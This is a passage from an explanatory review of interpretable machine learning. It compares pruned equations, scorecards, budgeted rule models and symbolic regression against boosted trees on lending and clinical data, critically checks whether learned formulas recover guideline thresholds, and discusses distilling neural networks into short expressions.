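| Pruned equation | 0.885 | 0.647 | 0.377 | 0.675 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.381 | 0.621 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 | 0.333 | 0.303 | 0.018 |
| Tally | 0.300 | 0.291 | 0.334 | 0.017 |
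| Guessing | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.221 | 0.002 |

Pruning hardly reduced accuracy, even though it cut the inputs from 42 to about seven on loan default and from 30 to three on card fraud. Lumadjeng and colleagues also trained equations that were limited to this length from the start. These did slightly better than the pruned ones, and on card fraud the short equation scored 0.691, above the full equation's 0.677. This supports Rudin's view, but the comparison is with a longer equation of the same kind, not with boosted trees.

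The inputs behind the loan figures include interest received so far and the time since the last payment, which a lender knows only after granting the loan. A score of 0.886 is therefore weak evidence of how well an equation could screen applicants.

These inputs also help explain why the later versions did so badly on loans. In one of the five runs, interest received had a power of 1.92 and total payments a power of −1.77, so the equation depended largely on the ratio of the two. The directional rule keeps the ratio but raises the power of income from 0.22 to 1, which gives a weak input as much influence as a strong one. The scorecard loses the ratio. It gives points for high interest and for low total payments, but interest is part of what a borrower pays, so few borrowers are likely to meet both conditions. In the account-fraud equation, two inputs had far larger powers than the others,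 and discarding the strengths reduced performance by only 0.008.

Lumadjeng and colleagues put every cut-off at the median, or at the midpoint for yes-or-no inputs, to isolate the effect of replacing values with conditions. Such cut-offs are a poor choice for rare events. If three independent conditions are each true for half of all transactions, one transaction in eight meets all three. Even if those included every fraud, only about 1.4% of them would be fraudulent, which is close to what the scorecard and tally achieved. A program such as RiskSLIM, which chooses points to fit the data, could do better with well-chosen cut-offs. Rudin had earlier objected that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts of a complex model. The scorecard results are open to that objection, and Lumadjeng and colleagues say they did not measure the best possible scorecards.

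### Why accuracy and fidelity come apart

The same experiment measured fidelity to the full equation with Kendall's tau:

| Version | Loan default | Account fraud | Credit-card default | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned equation | 0.846 | 0.845 | 0.820 | 0.698 |
| Directional rule | 0.568 | 0.831 | 0.744 | 0.614 |
| Scorecard | 0.206 | 0.670 | 0.375 | 0.259 |
| Tally | 0.196 | 0.656 | 0.530 | 0.406 |

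Pruning reduced tau to between 0.70 and 0.85 but hardly changed PR-AUC. PR-AUC depends only on how positive cases rank relative to negative ones, whereas tau counts every pair. In the loan data, 10.1% of borrowers defaulted, so only 18% of pairs contain one defaulter and one non-defaulter. A shorter equation can reorder the other 82% without changing PR-AUC.

For the directional rule, Lumadjeng and colleagues can predict this loss before building the rule. They use the fitted powers and the training data to calculate ρ, the correlation between the logarithms of the two scores, then convert it with tau = (2/π) × arcsin ρ. On credit-card default, the average predicted tau was 0.731 and the observed tau was 0.744. The method failed on account fraud, with an average error of 0.236. The main inputs in that task are small counts, and many customers tie.

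The researchers also checked calibration, for example whether about 10% of the cases given a 10% probability turned out positive. After they adjusted the probabilities on separate data, every version was well calibrated, including the card-fraud tally that found almost no fraud. A rule that gives every case the average risk is also well calibrated, so good calibration is not evidence that a short rule distinguishes risky cases from safe ones.

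### Which version people preferred

Lumadjeng and colleagues showed the four shortened versions of the loan and account-fraud rules to 36 people and analysed the answers of 34, of whom 14 had a background in finance or risk and 20 were AI researchers. Respondents correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of answers. They rated all three simpler versions as easier to understand than the pruned equation.

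People from finance said they would use the directional rule in 57% of assessments and a scorecard or tally in 29%. AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and a scorecard or tally in 72%. Nobody saw accuracy figures, so the AI researchers did not know that the versions they preferred were much less accurate. The survey was small, and its questions were about the direction of an effect, which is easier to work out than a decision.

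### A budget of about 120 components

Lumadjeng and colleagues shortened an existing equation. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, instead sets a budget before fitting the model and compares the result with boosted trees. The method divides numeric inputs into ranges and scores pairs of inputs by

I(a, b; y) − I(a; y) − I(b; y),

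where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the inputs reduces uncertainty about the outcome y. In the example of the two blood markers, each marker alone contributes nothing, while the pair settles the outcome and scores one bit. The pattern version of the method then lets high-scoring inputs into a search for patterns of one or two conditions. The arithmetic version adds terms such as the product or difference of two inputs. Both keep the highest-ranked components that fit the budget and give each a weight by logistic regression.

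Krishnamoorthy tested six models on 24 real and 16 artificial data sets. XGBoost and LightGBM are programs for boosted trees, and RuleFit selects and weights rules taken from an ensemble of trees.

| Model | Mean AUROC | Mean components |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model | 0.9188 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 0.9168 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 0.9118 | 131 |
| Budgeted, pattern version | 0.9105 | 122 |
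| Budgeted, arithmetic version | 0.9048 | 120 |

The arithmetic version scores 1.4 points below the additive model, 1.3 below LightGBM and 1.2 below XGBoost. A gap of 1.4 points means 14 more wrongly ordered pairs in every 1,000. Only the difference from the additive model was statistically significant.

A model with 120 components is short compared with 3,415 leaves, but not compared with the lender's nine-node rule. Even if each component were only a weight times an input, their sum would have 479 nodes. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once. An applicant could not take in the whole model at a glance, but a risk department could review its components one by one, and Krishnamoorthy suggests that organisations set the budget to match their capacity for review. Krishnamoorthy also tested a version with 42 components, which averaged only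 0.821, but that version could not handle interactions, so its smaller size may not explain the lower score.

The averages hide large differences between data sets. This table takes the better of the two budgeted versions and the better of the two boosted-tree programs:

| Data set | Cases | Budgeted model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
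| Re-arrest | 7,214 | 0.731 | 0.730 |
| Customers leaving a telecoms firm | 7,043 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 0.772 | 0.783 |
| FICO home-equity loans | 9,871 | 0.899 | 0.924 |
| Speech sounds | 5,404 | 0.915 | 0.961 |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 0.838 | 0.910 |

On the FICO loans, the additive model, which people can inspect curve by curve, scored 0.922, almost level with boosted trees. This agrees with what Rudin reported from the competition. The budgeted model, which is much more compact, lost a noticeable 2.5 points.

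The largest losses are on the speech data, which have five inputs, and the wine data, which have eleven, although other data sets have more. Krishnamoorthy attributes such losses to complicated non-linear relationships, which a few ranges and pairwise terms cannot approximate closely. The choice of components also affects accuracy. On an artificial problem based on remainders after division, the arithmetic version scored 0.710 and the pattern version 0.997. When Krishnamoorthy hid two interacting pairs among 100 inputs, the arithmetic version was shorter than the XGBoost model and still scored higher (0.960 against 0.881), because its search looks specifically for such pairs.

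### When the cost is small and when it is large

A size limit reduces accuracy less when only a few inputs are informative. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (Rovito and Virgolin, 2025) predicts how long patients will survive or stay free of an event such as a relapse. Each model is a sum of several expressions with at most seven nodes each. Accuracy is measured with the concordance index, which resembles AUROC but measures how well the model ranks patients by survival time. The figures are medians over 50 random splits.

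| Data set | Expressions, 3 inputs | Expressions, 7 inputs | Boosted trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.784 | 0.800 |
| Seriously ill patients | 0.652 | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.662 |
| Framingham heart study | 0.736 | 0.751 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Breast cancer, survival | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.668 | 0.671 |
| Breast cancer, relapse | 0.615 | 0.613 | 0.617 | 0.621 |

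Going from three inputs to seven never added more than 1.5 points. When Rovito and Virgolin allowed as many inputs as the search could use, both black boxes were still significantly better on liver disease and relapse, but not on the other three data sets. A formula with three inputs can still be hard to read. One of their examples for liver disease has five terms, including the logarithm of a logarithm.

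Short rules also have an advantage when data are scarce, because a long model can more easily fit accidents in the sample. Wilstrup and Kasak (2021), in *Symbolic regression outperforms other models for small data sets*, trained five kinds of model on 250 cases at a time and tested them on at least 750 others. Short expressions gave the best predictions in 132 of 240 trials, random forests in 37 and boosted trees in 36. Both researchers worked for the company that makes the symbolic regression program they tested. They also left most settings of the rival methods at their defaults, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

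Later results for small medical data sets are less favourable. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy tested a tree-based model with an average of 72 conditions on twelve data sets, ten of which had fewer than 500 cases. The model's mean AUROC was 0.830, against 0.838 for XGBoost and 0.853 for an additive model. It did worse than XGBoost on eleven data sets and tied on the other, but the median difference was only 0.6 points. A stricter version, which let each input appear in only one part of the model, scored a further 1.8 points lower on average and used only 11 fewer conditions.

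The form a rule is allowed to take can matter more than its length. On the Taiwanese credit-card data, Kanziga and colleagues' logistic regression was 5.6 points behind boosted trees. Krishnamoorthy's budgeted model, which allows thresholds and pairs of inputs, was only 1.1 points behind in a separate test on the same data. Lenders who compare boosted trees only with a plain weighted sum, such as logistic regression, may therefore overestimate how much accuracy they would lose by using a readable rule.

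Semenova and colleagues (2019) suggest a quick test to run before searching for a short rule. If several standard methods perform about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set may be large and the search is more likely to succeed. Similar scores are encouraging only if they are also good. One of Krishnamoorthy's artificial data sets uses parity, meaning that the outcome depends on whether an odd or even number of conditions hold. All six models scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on it, no better than guessing. Yet if three conditions are coded as +1 and −1, their product expresses parity in five nodes.

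## Do learned formulas recover the thresholds that clinicians use?

Comparing a rule's thresholds with accepted standards is one audit task that can be tested directly in medicine. Guidelines set the threshold for raised blood pressure at 130 mmHg, for example, and treat blood lactate above 2 mmol/L as a warning sign in sepsis. A doctor can check whether a formula learned from patient records matches these thresholds.

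Two recent methods add conditions to symbolic regression to make such cut-points visible. One recovered many of the cut-points in two hospital triage scores almost exactly. The other came within 10% of the guideline for only four of 13 thresholds. In both studies, the researchers calculated the target from the same measurements they gave the program, so the results show how well a program can rediscover a known rule but don't test how well it predicts what happens to patients.

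### Why smooth formulas hide thresholds

A formula made of sums, products and roots usually has no fixed cut-point for any one input. Deng, Cong and colleagues (2025) report in *Logistic-Gated Operators Enable Auditable Unit-Aware Thresholds in Symbolic Regression* that PySR described metabolic risk partly with the term √(glucose × systolic pressure). Suppose a clinic used that term alone and flagged anyone who scored above 114. A patient with a fasting glucose of 100 mg/dL would be flagged above a systolic pressure of about 130. At a glucose of 90 the cut-point would be about 144, and at 110 it would be about 118. A doctor could easily work out each figure but would have no single threshold to compare with the guideline.

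A smooth formula can approximate a jump at a fixed point with the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + exp(a × (x − b))), where a is a negative constant. This curve takes ten nodes when built from ordinary operators. The sum of two such curves takes 21, so a limit of 20 nodes would allow only one.

### Brush: a node that splits the cases

*Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (Imai Aldeia, Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes the split node in Brush, one of the genetic programming systems in the benchmark results above. The node has three branches: a condition, an expression for cases where the condition exceeds a threshold τ, and an expression for the rest. Each branch can be any expression, including another split, and a split can appear anywhere in the formula.

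Most programs tune constants by following the slope of the loss. This doesn't work for τ, because a small change in a threshold usually moves no patient from one side to the other, so the loss stays the same. Brush instead looks for the τ that makes outcomes within each group as similar as possible, by minimising

variance(left) / n(left) + variance(right) / n(right),

where n is the number of cases in a group. Take six invented patients with breathing rates of 14, 16, 18, 22, 24 and 28 a minute and risk scores of 2, 0, 1, 9, 11 and 10. A cut between 18 and 22 gives 0.44, while a cut between 16 and 18 gives 4.42, so Brush would choose the first. It fits any constants in the condition before it looks for τ, then fits each branch using only the cases that reach it.

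Imai Aldeia and colleagues tested whether Brush could recover two scores that hospitals use to spot patients who may deteriorate. They used the emergency-department records of 10,000 patients at one Boston hospital, with 77 variables per patient. The Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score (CART) gives points for breathing rate, heart rate, diastolic blood pressure and age, and the researchers counted 12 points or more as high risk. Their simplified version of the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) uses systolic pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, with a cut-off of 3 points. About 9% of patients were high risk by CART and 11% by MEWS, so random guessing would give PR-AUCs of about 0.09 and 0.11.

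The table shows averages over 25 runs. FEAT, an earlier symbolic regression program from the same research group, fits a logistic regression to short expressions found by genetic programming.

| Method | PR-AUC, CART | Nodes, CART | Nodes, MEWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.00 | 8,390 | 22,200 |
| Decision tree | 0.99 | 38 | 64 |
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | 303 | 303 |
| FEAT | 0.69 | 61 | 56 |
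| Brush | 0.99 | 74 | 62 |

Removing the split nodes lowered Brush's PR-AUC from 0.99 to 0.78 on CART and from 0.95 to 0.88 on MEWS. But an ordinary decision tree matched Brush on CART with about half as many nodes, and beat it on MEWS. This is not surprising, since both scores consist of thresholds and a decision tree is made entirely of them.

Brush has a clearer advantage when the target involves arithmetic. Imai Aldeia and colleagues also tested whether each method could recover mean arterial pressure, which is one third of systolic pressure plus two thirds of diastolic pressure. Brush fitted it perfectly with about 13 nodes. The decision tree used about 11,700 nodes and reached an R² of only 0.81, because it approximates a sloping surface with thousands of flat steps. A program that allows both arithmetic and splits is useful when the analyst doesn't know beforehand which the rule requires.

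### Reading a 62-node formula

Imai Aldeia and colleagues published one of Brush's formulas for the CART task in full. It has 62 nodes, a PR-AUC of 0.92 and a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on high-risk patients and the accuracy on other patients) of 0.99. They chose it as the smallest formula that scored at least 0.90 on both measures in the test data, so these figures are somewhat inflated.

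The formula is a chain of conditions that produces a number, which a logistic function turns into a probability. Each row below shows one of the chain's eight possible endings and the points the original score would give.

| Patients | Formula's output | Probability | CART points (high risk from 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate 21 or more | 1.00 | 0.73 | 8 or more |
| Slower breathing, diastolic pressure 50 or more, heart rate 140 or more | 0.39 | 0.60 | 13 or more |
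| The same, but heart rate 110 to 139 and age 70 or over | 0.39 | 0.60 | 13 |
| The same, but heart rate 110 to 139 and age under 70 | −5233.87 | 0 | 4 to 8 |
| The same, but heart rate under 110 | 1 − diastolic pressure | Almost 0 | 0 to 9 |
| Slower breathing, diastolic pressure under 50, age 71 or over | 0.39 | 0.60 | 13 or more |
| The same, but age 69 or 70 | age − heart rate | Usually near 0 or 1 | 8 or more |
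| The same, but age under 69 | −189.94 / oxygen saturation | About 0.13 | 4 to 30 |

The learned cut-points at a breathing rate of 21, a diastolic pressure of 50, heart rates of 110 and 140 and an age of 70 all match boundaries in the original score. With a probability cut-off of 0.5, rows two to six give the right decision for every patient they cover.

The other three rows contain mistakes that don't show in the summary figures. In the first, the formula flags a 40-year-old who breathes 22 times a minute and is otherwise normal, although CART gives this patient 8 points, which is not high risk. The formula uses the breathing rate at which CART starts adding points as if that rate were enough to make a patient high risk.

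The formula in the seventh row wrongly lowers the predicted risk as heart rate rises. For a 70-year-old with a diastolic pressure of 45, the output is 5 and the probability is 0.99 at a heart rate of 65. At a heart rate of 100, the output is −30 and the probability is practically zero. CART never lowers a patient's score for a faster heartbeat, and it would count this patient as high risk at both heart rates.

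Oxygen saturation, in the last row, was not used to make the labels, and Imai Aldeia and colleagues say that the term may be an artefact. Its effect is also in the wrong direction, because the predicted risk drops from 0.13 to 0.09 if a patient's saturation falls from 98% to 80%. The output is always negative, so this row never flags anyone at a cut-off of 0.5. It therefore misses a 30-year-old with a diastolic pressure of 30, who gets 13 points for that pressure alone.

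An auditor can find all of these errors with the formula, the scoring table and a calculator. Comparing only the thresholds would miss them, because every threshold in the formula is at or within a year of a boundary in the score.

The published MEWS formula, with 68 nodes, has similar strengths and faults. Its cut-points for heart rate (111), systolic pressure (200) and temperature (38.5 °C) match the original. But a heart rate of 111 is enough for the formula to flag a patient, although MEWS gives it only 2 of the 3 points required. This shortcut will often give the right answer, because an ordinary breathing rate of 15 to 20 breaths a minute adds the third point. The formula also uses the number of hospital admissions in the past year, which MEWS does not use.

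### Logistic gates

Deng and colleagues add a new operator, a gate that opens gradually as an input rises:

gate(x) = σ(a(x − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The gate's value runs from 0 to 1 and is exactly one half at x = b. The constant a sets how steeply it rises. Before the search, the program standardises each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so it learns b in standard deviations from the average. To get the threshold back in physical units, it calculates

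threshold = mean + standard deviation × b.

Suppose systolic pressure has a mean of 120 mmHg and a standard deviation of 16. A learned b of 0.5 then means a threshold of 128 mmHg. If a is 4, the gate's value is 0.12 at a pressure of 120, 0.88 at 136 and 0.98 at 144, so it rises gradually around the threshold. If a is 40, the value goes from 0.08 at 127 to 0.92 at 129, which is close to a true cut-off. An auditor therefore needs a as well as b to tell how sharp the threshold is.

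The researchers call this version a hard gate, to distinguish it from a soft gate, which also multiplies the result by x. Steep gates cause the same fitting problem as Brush's splits. After the search, their program tries 25 candidate thresholds for each gate, spread across the observed values. It keeps the best one and then adjusts the steepness.

Adding hard gates to the researchers' own search program raised the median R² from 0.78 to 0.84 on an intensive-care risk score and from 0.65 to 0.71 on a metabolic score. It didn't help on hydraulic machinery, where the relationships are mostly smooth. Operon reached 0.91 on the intensive-care score with smooth formulas, so gates weren't necessary for accuracy there, even though medical thresholds matter for that score. The gated formulas weren't especially short, with medians of 46 to 60 nodes on the three main health data sets.

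### How close the thresholds came to the guidelines

Deng and colleagues compare 13 learned thresholds with guidelines. The thresholds come from intensive-care records from one Boston hospital, an intensive-care database covering many US hospitals, and a US national health survey. Four are within 10% of the guideline, three more are within 20%, and six differ by more than 20%. Adding two other medical data sets and the hydraulic one brings the totals to 8 of 21 within 10% and 12 of 21 within 20%.

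These are some of the medical examples:

| Measurement | Guideline | Learned | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure, survey (mmHg) | 130 | 128.3 | 1% |
| Waist, survey (cm) | 88 | 92.7 | 5% |
| Mean arterial pressure, Boston (mmHg) | 65 | 70 | 8% |
| Oxygen saturation, many hospitals (%) | 92 | 76 | 17% |
| Lactate, many hospitals (mmol/L) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 26% |
| Coma scale, many hospitals (points) | 8 | 13 | 63% |
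| Triglycerides, survey (mg/dL) | 150 | 30 | 80% |
| Lactate, Boston (mmol/L) | 2.0 | 4.7 | 136% |

Relative error is a poor criterion for this audit because it compares an error with the threshold's distance from zero, and no living patient has an oxygen saturation near zero. A saturation of 92% is a common alarm level and 76% is a severe emergency, yet 76% counts as near 92% because the difference is less than a fifth of 92. A lactate threshold of 2.5 instead of 2.0 counts as far off, although the gap is small compared with the range seen in intensive care.

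Temperature shows the problem even more clearly. If a guideline defined fever as 38.5 °C and a program learned 35 °C, which is hypothermia, the relative error would be 9%. In Fahrenheit, the same mistake would be a 6% error.

Checking which patients a different threshold would affect is more informative. Deng and colleagues did this for a few inputs, using each one alone to identify patients with a high risk score. The first figure in each pair is the share of high-risk patients flagged, and the second is the share of other patients left unflagged.

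| Measurement | At the guideline | At the learned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, Boston | 77% and 82% | 18% and 98% |
| Coma scale, many hospitals | 54% and 73% | 71% and 52% |
| Waist, survey | 92% and 57% | 82% and 68% |
| Triglycerides, survey | 29% and 98% | 99% and 5% |

The waist threshold involves a modest trade-off between the two kinds of error. The lactate gate would miss four in five high-risk patients if a hospital used it for screening. Deng and colleagues interpret it as a marker of extreme risk and the coma-scale gate as an early warning. Both interpretations could be right, but the team chose them after seeing the results. They reject the triglyceride gate, which flags almost everyone, as a failure that the audit exposed.

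The learned thresholds also vary widely. Among the 100 top-ranked formulas for the Boston patients, the middle half of the thresholds ranged from 2.2 to 5.3 mmol/L for lactate and from 1.5 to 4.9 mg/dL for creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble. A doctor who saw only one of these formulas might conclude that the program matched the guideline, or that it responded only to patients in shock. The threshold for mean arterial pressure barely varied, but only 11 of the 100 formulas contained one.

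The paper's main result changed between versions. The first version, from October 2025, reported seven thresholds, five within 10% of the guideline values and all within 20%. The intensive-care lactate threshold was 1.89 in that version and 4.7 in the third, from January 2026. The guideline value used for waist circumference also changed, from 94 cm to 88 cm. Accepted cut-offs differ between men and women, so an auditor has to choose a standard before measuring how far a learned threshold is from it.

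### A gate that is missing from the original formula

Deng and colleagues simplify their best formula for the Boston patients to the sum of a constant, a term for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and a gate on lactate with a steepness of 3.83 and a threshold of 4.7 mmol/L. Their supplement also prints the expression as the search program returned it, but it doesn't match the simplified form.

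In the original expression, no gate acts on lactate. The gate with a steepness of 3.83 takes its input from another gate, which acts on 1 divided by vasopressor use. Lactate appears only as a multiplier and inside square roots such as √(coma scale − lactate). The simplified version omits the coma scale. Elsewhere, the supplement describes the best formula for these patients as having no gate.

The conversion to physical units is another reason for doubt. The learned b is −0.03, which puts the threshold almost at the average. If the threshold is 4.7, average lactate must also be about 4.7. But the reported figures imply that only about 12% of patients were above that level, so a few extreme values would have to pull the average far above most patients' levels.

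The simplification procedure is supposed to reject any change that alters a prediction by more than a billionth. A formula that uses the coma scale and one that ignores it generally cannot agree that closely. A doctor who compared 4.7 with the guideline would therefore be checking a threshold that the printed program never applies to lactate.

### Conflicting accuracy figures

Deng and colleagues compared hard gates with AutoScore, a program that builds medical scorecards, and with an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model. The figures below are mean AUROCs over ten runs, in which the gate method could evaluate 30,000 formulas.

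| Data | Gates, in the AutoScore comparison | AutoScore | Gates, in the boosting-machine comparison | Boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.927 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.998 |
| Many hospitals | 0.880 | 0.798 | 0.515 | 1.000 |

The same method with the same search budget gets two different results on each data set. On the second data set, one result is good and the other is close to guessing. The runs varied widely (mean 0.515, standard deviation 0.294), but chance may not be the only cause of the difference.

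The paper gives the same definition of high risk for both comparisons, and elsewhere reports that 59% of patients in the multi-hospital data meet it. In the comparison with the boosting machine, however, the gates have an accuracy of 0.896 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.945. A rule that flags every patient would get the same two scores if 89.6% of patients were high risk, and random guessing would get about the same PR-AUC as the gates, 0.897. The two comparisons may therefore have used different labels.

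The survey data have a similar discrepancy. Deng and colleagues report that 65% of participants were high risk, but their accuracy figures imply about 3%. On these data, the gates reached an AUROC of 0.709, against 0.996 for the boosting machine. Whichever figures are right, the boosting machine was far more accurate than the gates on all three data sets.

### Recovering a rule is easier than predicting an outcome

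The main limitation of this study, which also applies to Brush, is that the target was a composite score calculated from the inputs. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore reproduce it almost exactly, as the boosting machine's near-perfect results suggest. Neither test of thresholds used data on whether patients later died, recovered or had a cardiac arrest.

Such tests are still useful because the right answer is known. They can show that a search finds five relevant inputs among 77, or that it gets a direction wrong. But if a program learns a systolic threshold near 130 from a score designed around that guideline, the result is not independent evidence that 130 is correct. If the guideline were wrong, the formula would contain the same error and still pass the audit.

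*A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models* (La Cava, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested FEAT on a more demanding target. The task was to find patients with apparent treatment-resistant hypertension (high blood pressure that persists despite several drugs) in the records of about 1,200 patients. Such patients should be tested for a treatable hormone disorder. Reviewers had read each patient's chart to decide whether the condition was present, so the labels included human judgement that did not come from a simple formula.

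The results on 300 held-out patients, 24% of whom had the condition, look very different from those on the triage scores:

| Method | PR-AUC | AUROC | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.96 | 119,760 |
| FEAT | 0.78 | 0.93 | 11 |
| Logistic regression, all inputs | 0.78 | 0.91 | 331 |
| Logistic regression, selected inputs | 0.74 | 0.87 | 130 |
| Decision tree | 0.24 | 0.47 | 67 |

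The decision tree, which had recovered CART almost perfectly, did no better than guessing here. FEAT performed as well as a far larger logistic regression but well below the random forest. La Cava and colleagues found that FEAT's short formula wrongly flagged some patients with heart failure or kidney disease. A larger model gave such patients lower predictions because it used inputs that the formula left out.

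FEAT's formula adds six terms. The largest weight, 1.33, is for more than one visit while on three or more blood-pressure drugs. A mean systolic pressure above 128.6 mmHg has a weight of 0.95. Three other terms cover the number and regularity of visits while on several drugs and mentions of hypertension in clinical notes. The researchers prepared counts of visits on two, three or four drugs before the search began, so the inputs already contained much of what doctors know about the condition.

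The researchers had not expected the sixth term, a maximum blood calcium above 10.1 mg/dL. Patients with resistant hypertension were more likely to have had high calcium, which was also associated with longer use of certain diuretics and beta-blockers. La Cava and colleagues suspect that the term identifies patients on intensive treatment or with overactive parathyroid glands. An auditor who treated calcium as just another sign of high blood pressure would misunderstand why the formula includes it.

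La Cava and colleagues suggest rounding the thresholds to the more familiar 130 and 10. Rounding would make the formula easier to compare with guidelines, but a developer would have to measure its accuracy again because patients between the old and new thresholds would get different scores.

Among the 200 randomly drawn test patients, the formula found 62% of those with the condition, down from 82% in training. At the rate the condition occurs in primary care, about 70% of the patients it flagged would have it. In a separate test, when the researchers trained FEAT at some clinics and tested it at others, the PR-AUC was 0.77, almost unchanged. All the clinics belonged to one health system, and the task was to recognise a condition that patients already had, so this study did not test forecasting either.

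La Cava and colleagues wrote that their formulas would need further refinement and validation before doctors could use them. Cava Lab's *Interpretable Prediction Models* lists a 2025 follow-up that used large language models to learn rules for identifying the same condition. According to Cava Lab's *Intelligible Predictive Models*, researchers still need to study symbolic regression in routine clinical care. Deng and colleagues recommend a prospective evaluation, in which researchers fix the rule and then follow new patients, before any hospital relies on a learned threshold.

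## Can a neural network be converted into a short expression?

The formulas discussed earlier came directly from records of past cases. Distillation fits an expression to the outputs of a neural network that has already learned from those records. This works for small networks, and for single components of larger ones, when few inputs matter and the data follow a compact law. On a language model, it has so far produced formulas that save some computing time but can't be read as explanations.

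Suppose the invented lender uses a network to decide on loans. An analyst who wants to distil it has five things to do:

1. Choose the whole network or one component of it.
2. Sample inputs, either from real cases or by inventing some.
3. Run the network on those inputs and record the outputs.
4. Search for a short expression that reproduces the outputs.
5. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs.

The network can label as many invented applicants as the analyst wants, but the analyst has to decide which applicants to invent. If debt and late payments tend to rise together, varying them independently would create many applicants unlike any in the network's training data. The network's outputs for them may be close to arbitrary, and the search would use some of the expression's nodes to match those outputs.

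### Replacing the network or explaining it

If the formula replaces the network, it should be judged by how well it predicts defaults, and differences from the old network's predictions may even be improvements. If the network stays in use and the formula explains it as a whole, the formula has to match the network's predictions for every kind of applicant. A formula that explains the network near one case has to match it only for similar applicants, and can't be used to explain its predictions for anyone else.

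A single fidelity figure is a poor test of a global explanation. Suppose the network refuses employees who score above 0.5, as the lender's original formula does, but refuses self-employed applicants who score above 0.3. The surrogate is the original formula, which applies the 0.5 cut-off to everyone. In a test on 1,000 applicants, all 50 who are self-employed score between 0.3 and 0.5. The surrogate has 95% fidelity, although it accepts all 50 self-employed applicants and the network refuses them.

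| Applicants | Number | Network refuses | Formula refuses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 950 | 190 | 190 | 100% |
| Self-employed | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 240 | 190 | 95% |

The formula agrees with the network in 95% of cases but is wrong about every self-employed applicant. It therefore doesn't show how the network treats self-employed applicants, which is what an auditor would most want to know. An auditor who checked 20 applicants at random would have a 36% chance of drawing no self-employed people and seeing perfect agreement.

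If overall fidelity is F and a group makes up a share g of all cases, disagreement within the group can be as high as (1 − F) / g, up to a maximum of 100%. For a group that makes up 5% of cases, even with 99% overall fidelity, the formula could disagree with the network on one in five of the group's cases. To guarantee disagreement below 10% in that group from the overall figure alone, the analyst would need fidelity above 99.5%. Measuring fidelity separately for each group is much easier, if the analyst knows which groups to check.

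### Why physics suits the method

In the mid-1990s, before modern deep learning, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik built TREPAN, a program that turned a trained neural network into a decision tree. When too few training cases reached a branch, TREPAN generated more and labeled them with the network, so that there was enough data to choose each further split.

Free-form expressions came later, and the early successes were in physics. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (Cranmer, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on simulated bodies. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general method.

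Their graph network contains two small networks. The first takes a pair of particles and computes a list of numbers, called a message. The graph network adds up the messages that reach each particle, and the second small network converts the sum into an acceleration. Newtonian mechanics works the same way, because the forces that other bodies exert on a body add up, and the total divided by its mass gives its acceleration. The researchers therefore looked for a formula for the message alone.

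Splitting the problem makes the search far smaller. If each of two functions has a billion candidates, searching for both at once means considering 10^18 combinations, while searching separately means considering two billion. During training, a penalty on large messages pushed the network to use as few numbers as possible, which left fewer quantities to explain. The search recovered many of the simulated force laws, including one that switches off at short distances, but it sometimes failed.

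Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer, which was to predict how dense a clump of dark matter is from the clumps around it. Their new formula had an average error of 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. In a further test they withheld the densest fifth of the clumps, trained the network on the rest and extracted a formula of the same form:

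| Model | Error on training data | Error on the withheld clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the training data less closely than the network but did much better on the withheld clumps. As a replacement, it improved on the network in the cases where the two disagreed. That much disagreement would make a formula a bad explanation of a network still in use.

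A neural network is easier to convert into a short expression in physics than in lending. The force between two bodies depends on a handful of variables, and their units rule out many formulas because a distance can't be added to a mass. There is also good reason to expect a compact law behind the data. No such law governs loan defaults, and ratios of sums of money can be combined in almost any way without violating unit rules.

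Even in physics, a network can predict accurately without encoding the underlying law. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict planetary orbits. The predictions were accurate, but symbolic regression on them found a different force law for each sample instead of Newton's.

Tan and colleagues saw something similar when they trained several versions of a graph network on four force laws and searched for two message formulas per law. With a standard network, which had 100 numbers in each message, four of the eight searches found the correct form. With a version that pruned its messages down to two numbers during training, all eight did, apart from some small extra constants and missing directions. The two versions predicted accelerations about equally well, so their accuracy didn't indicate which one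 had a readable part.

The formulas also need careful interpretation. Those for two of the laws omitted the mass of the particle being pulled, because the network had learned to pass on accelerations, which are forces already divided by that mass. A reader who mistook the message for a force would get the physics wrong, even though the formula described the component correctly.

### Reducing the inputs first

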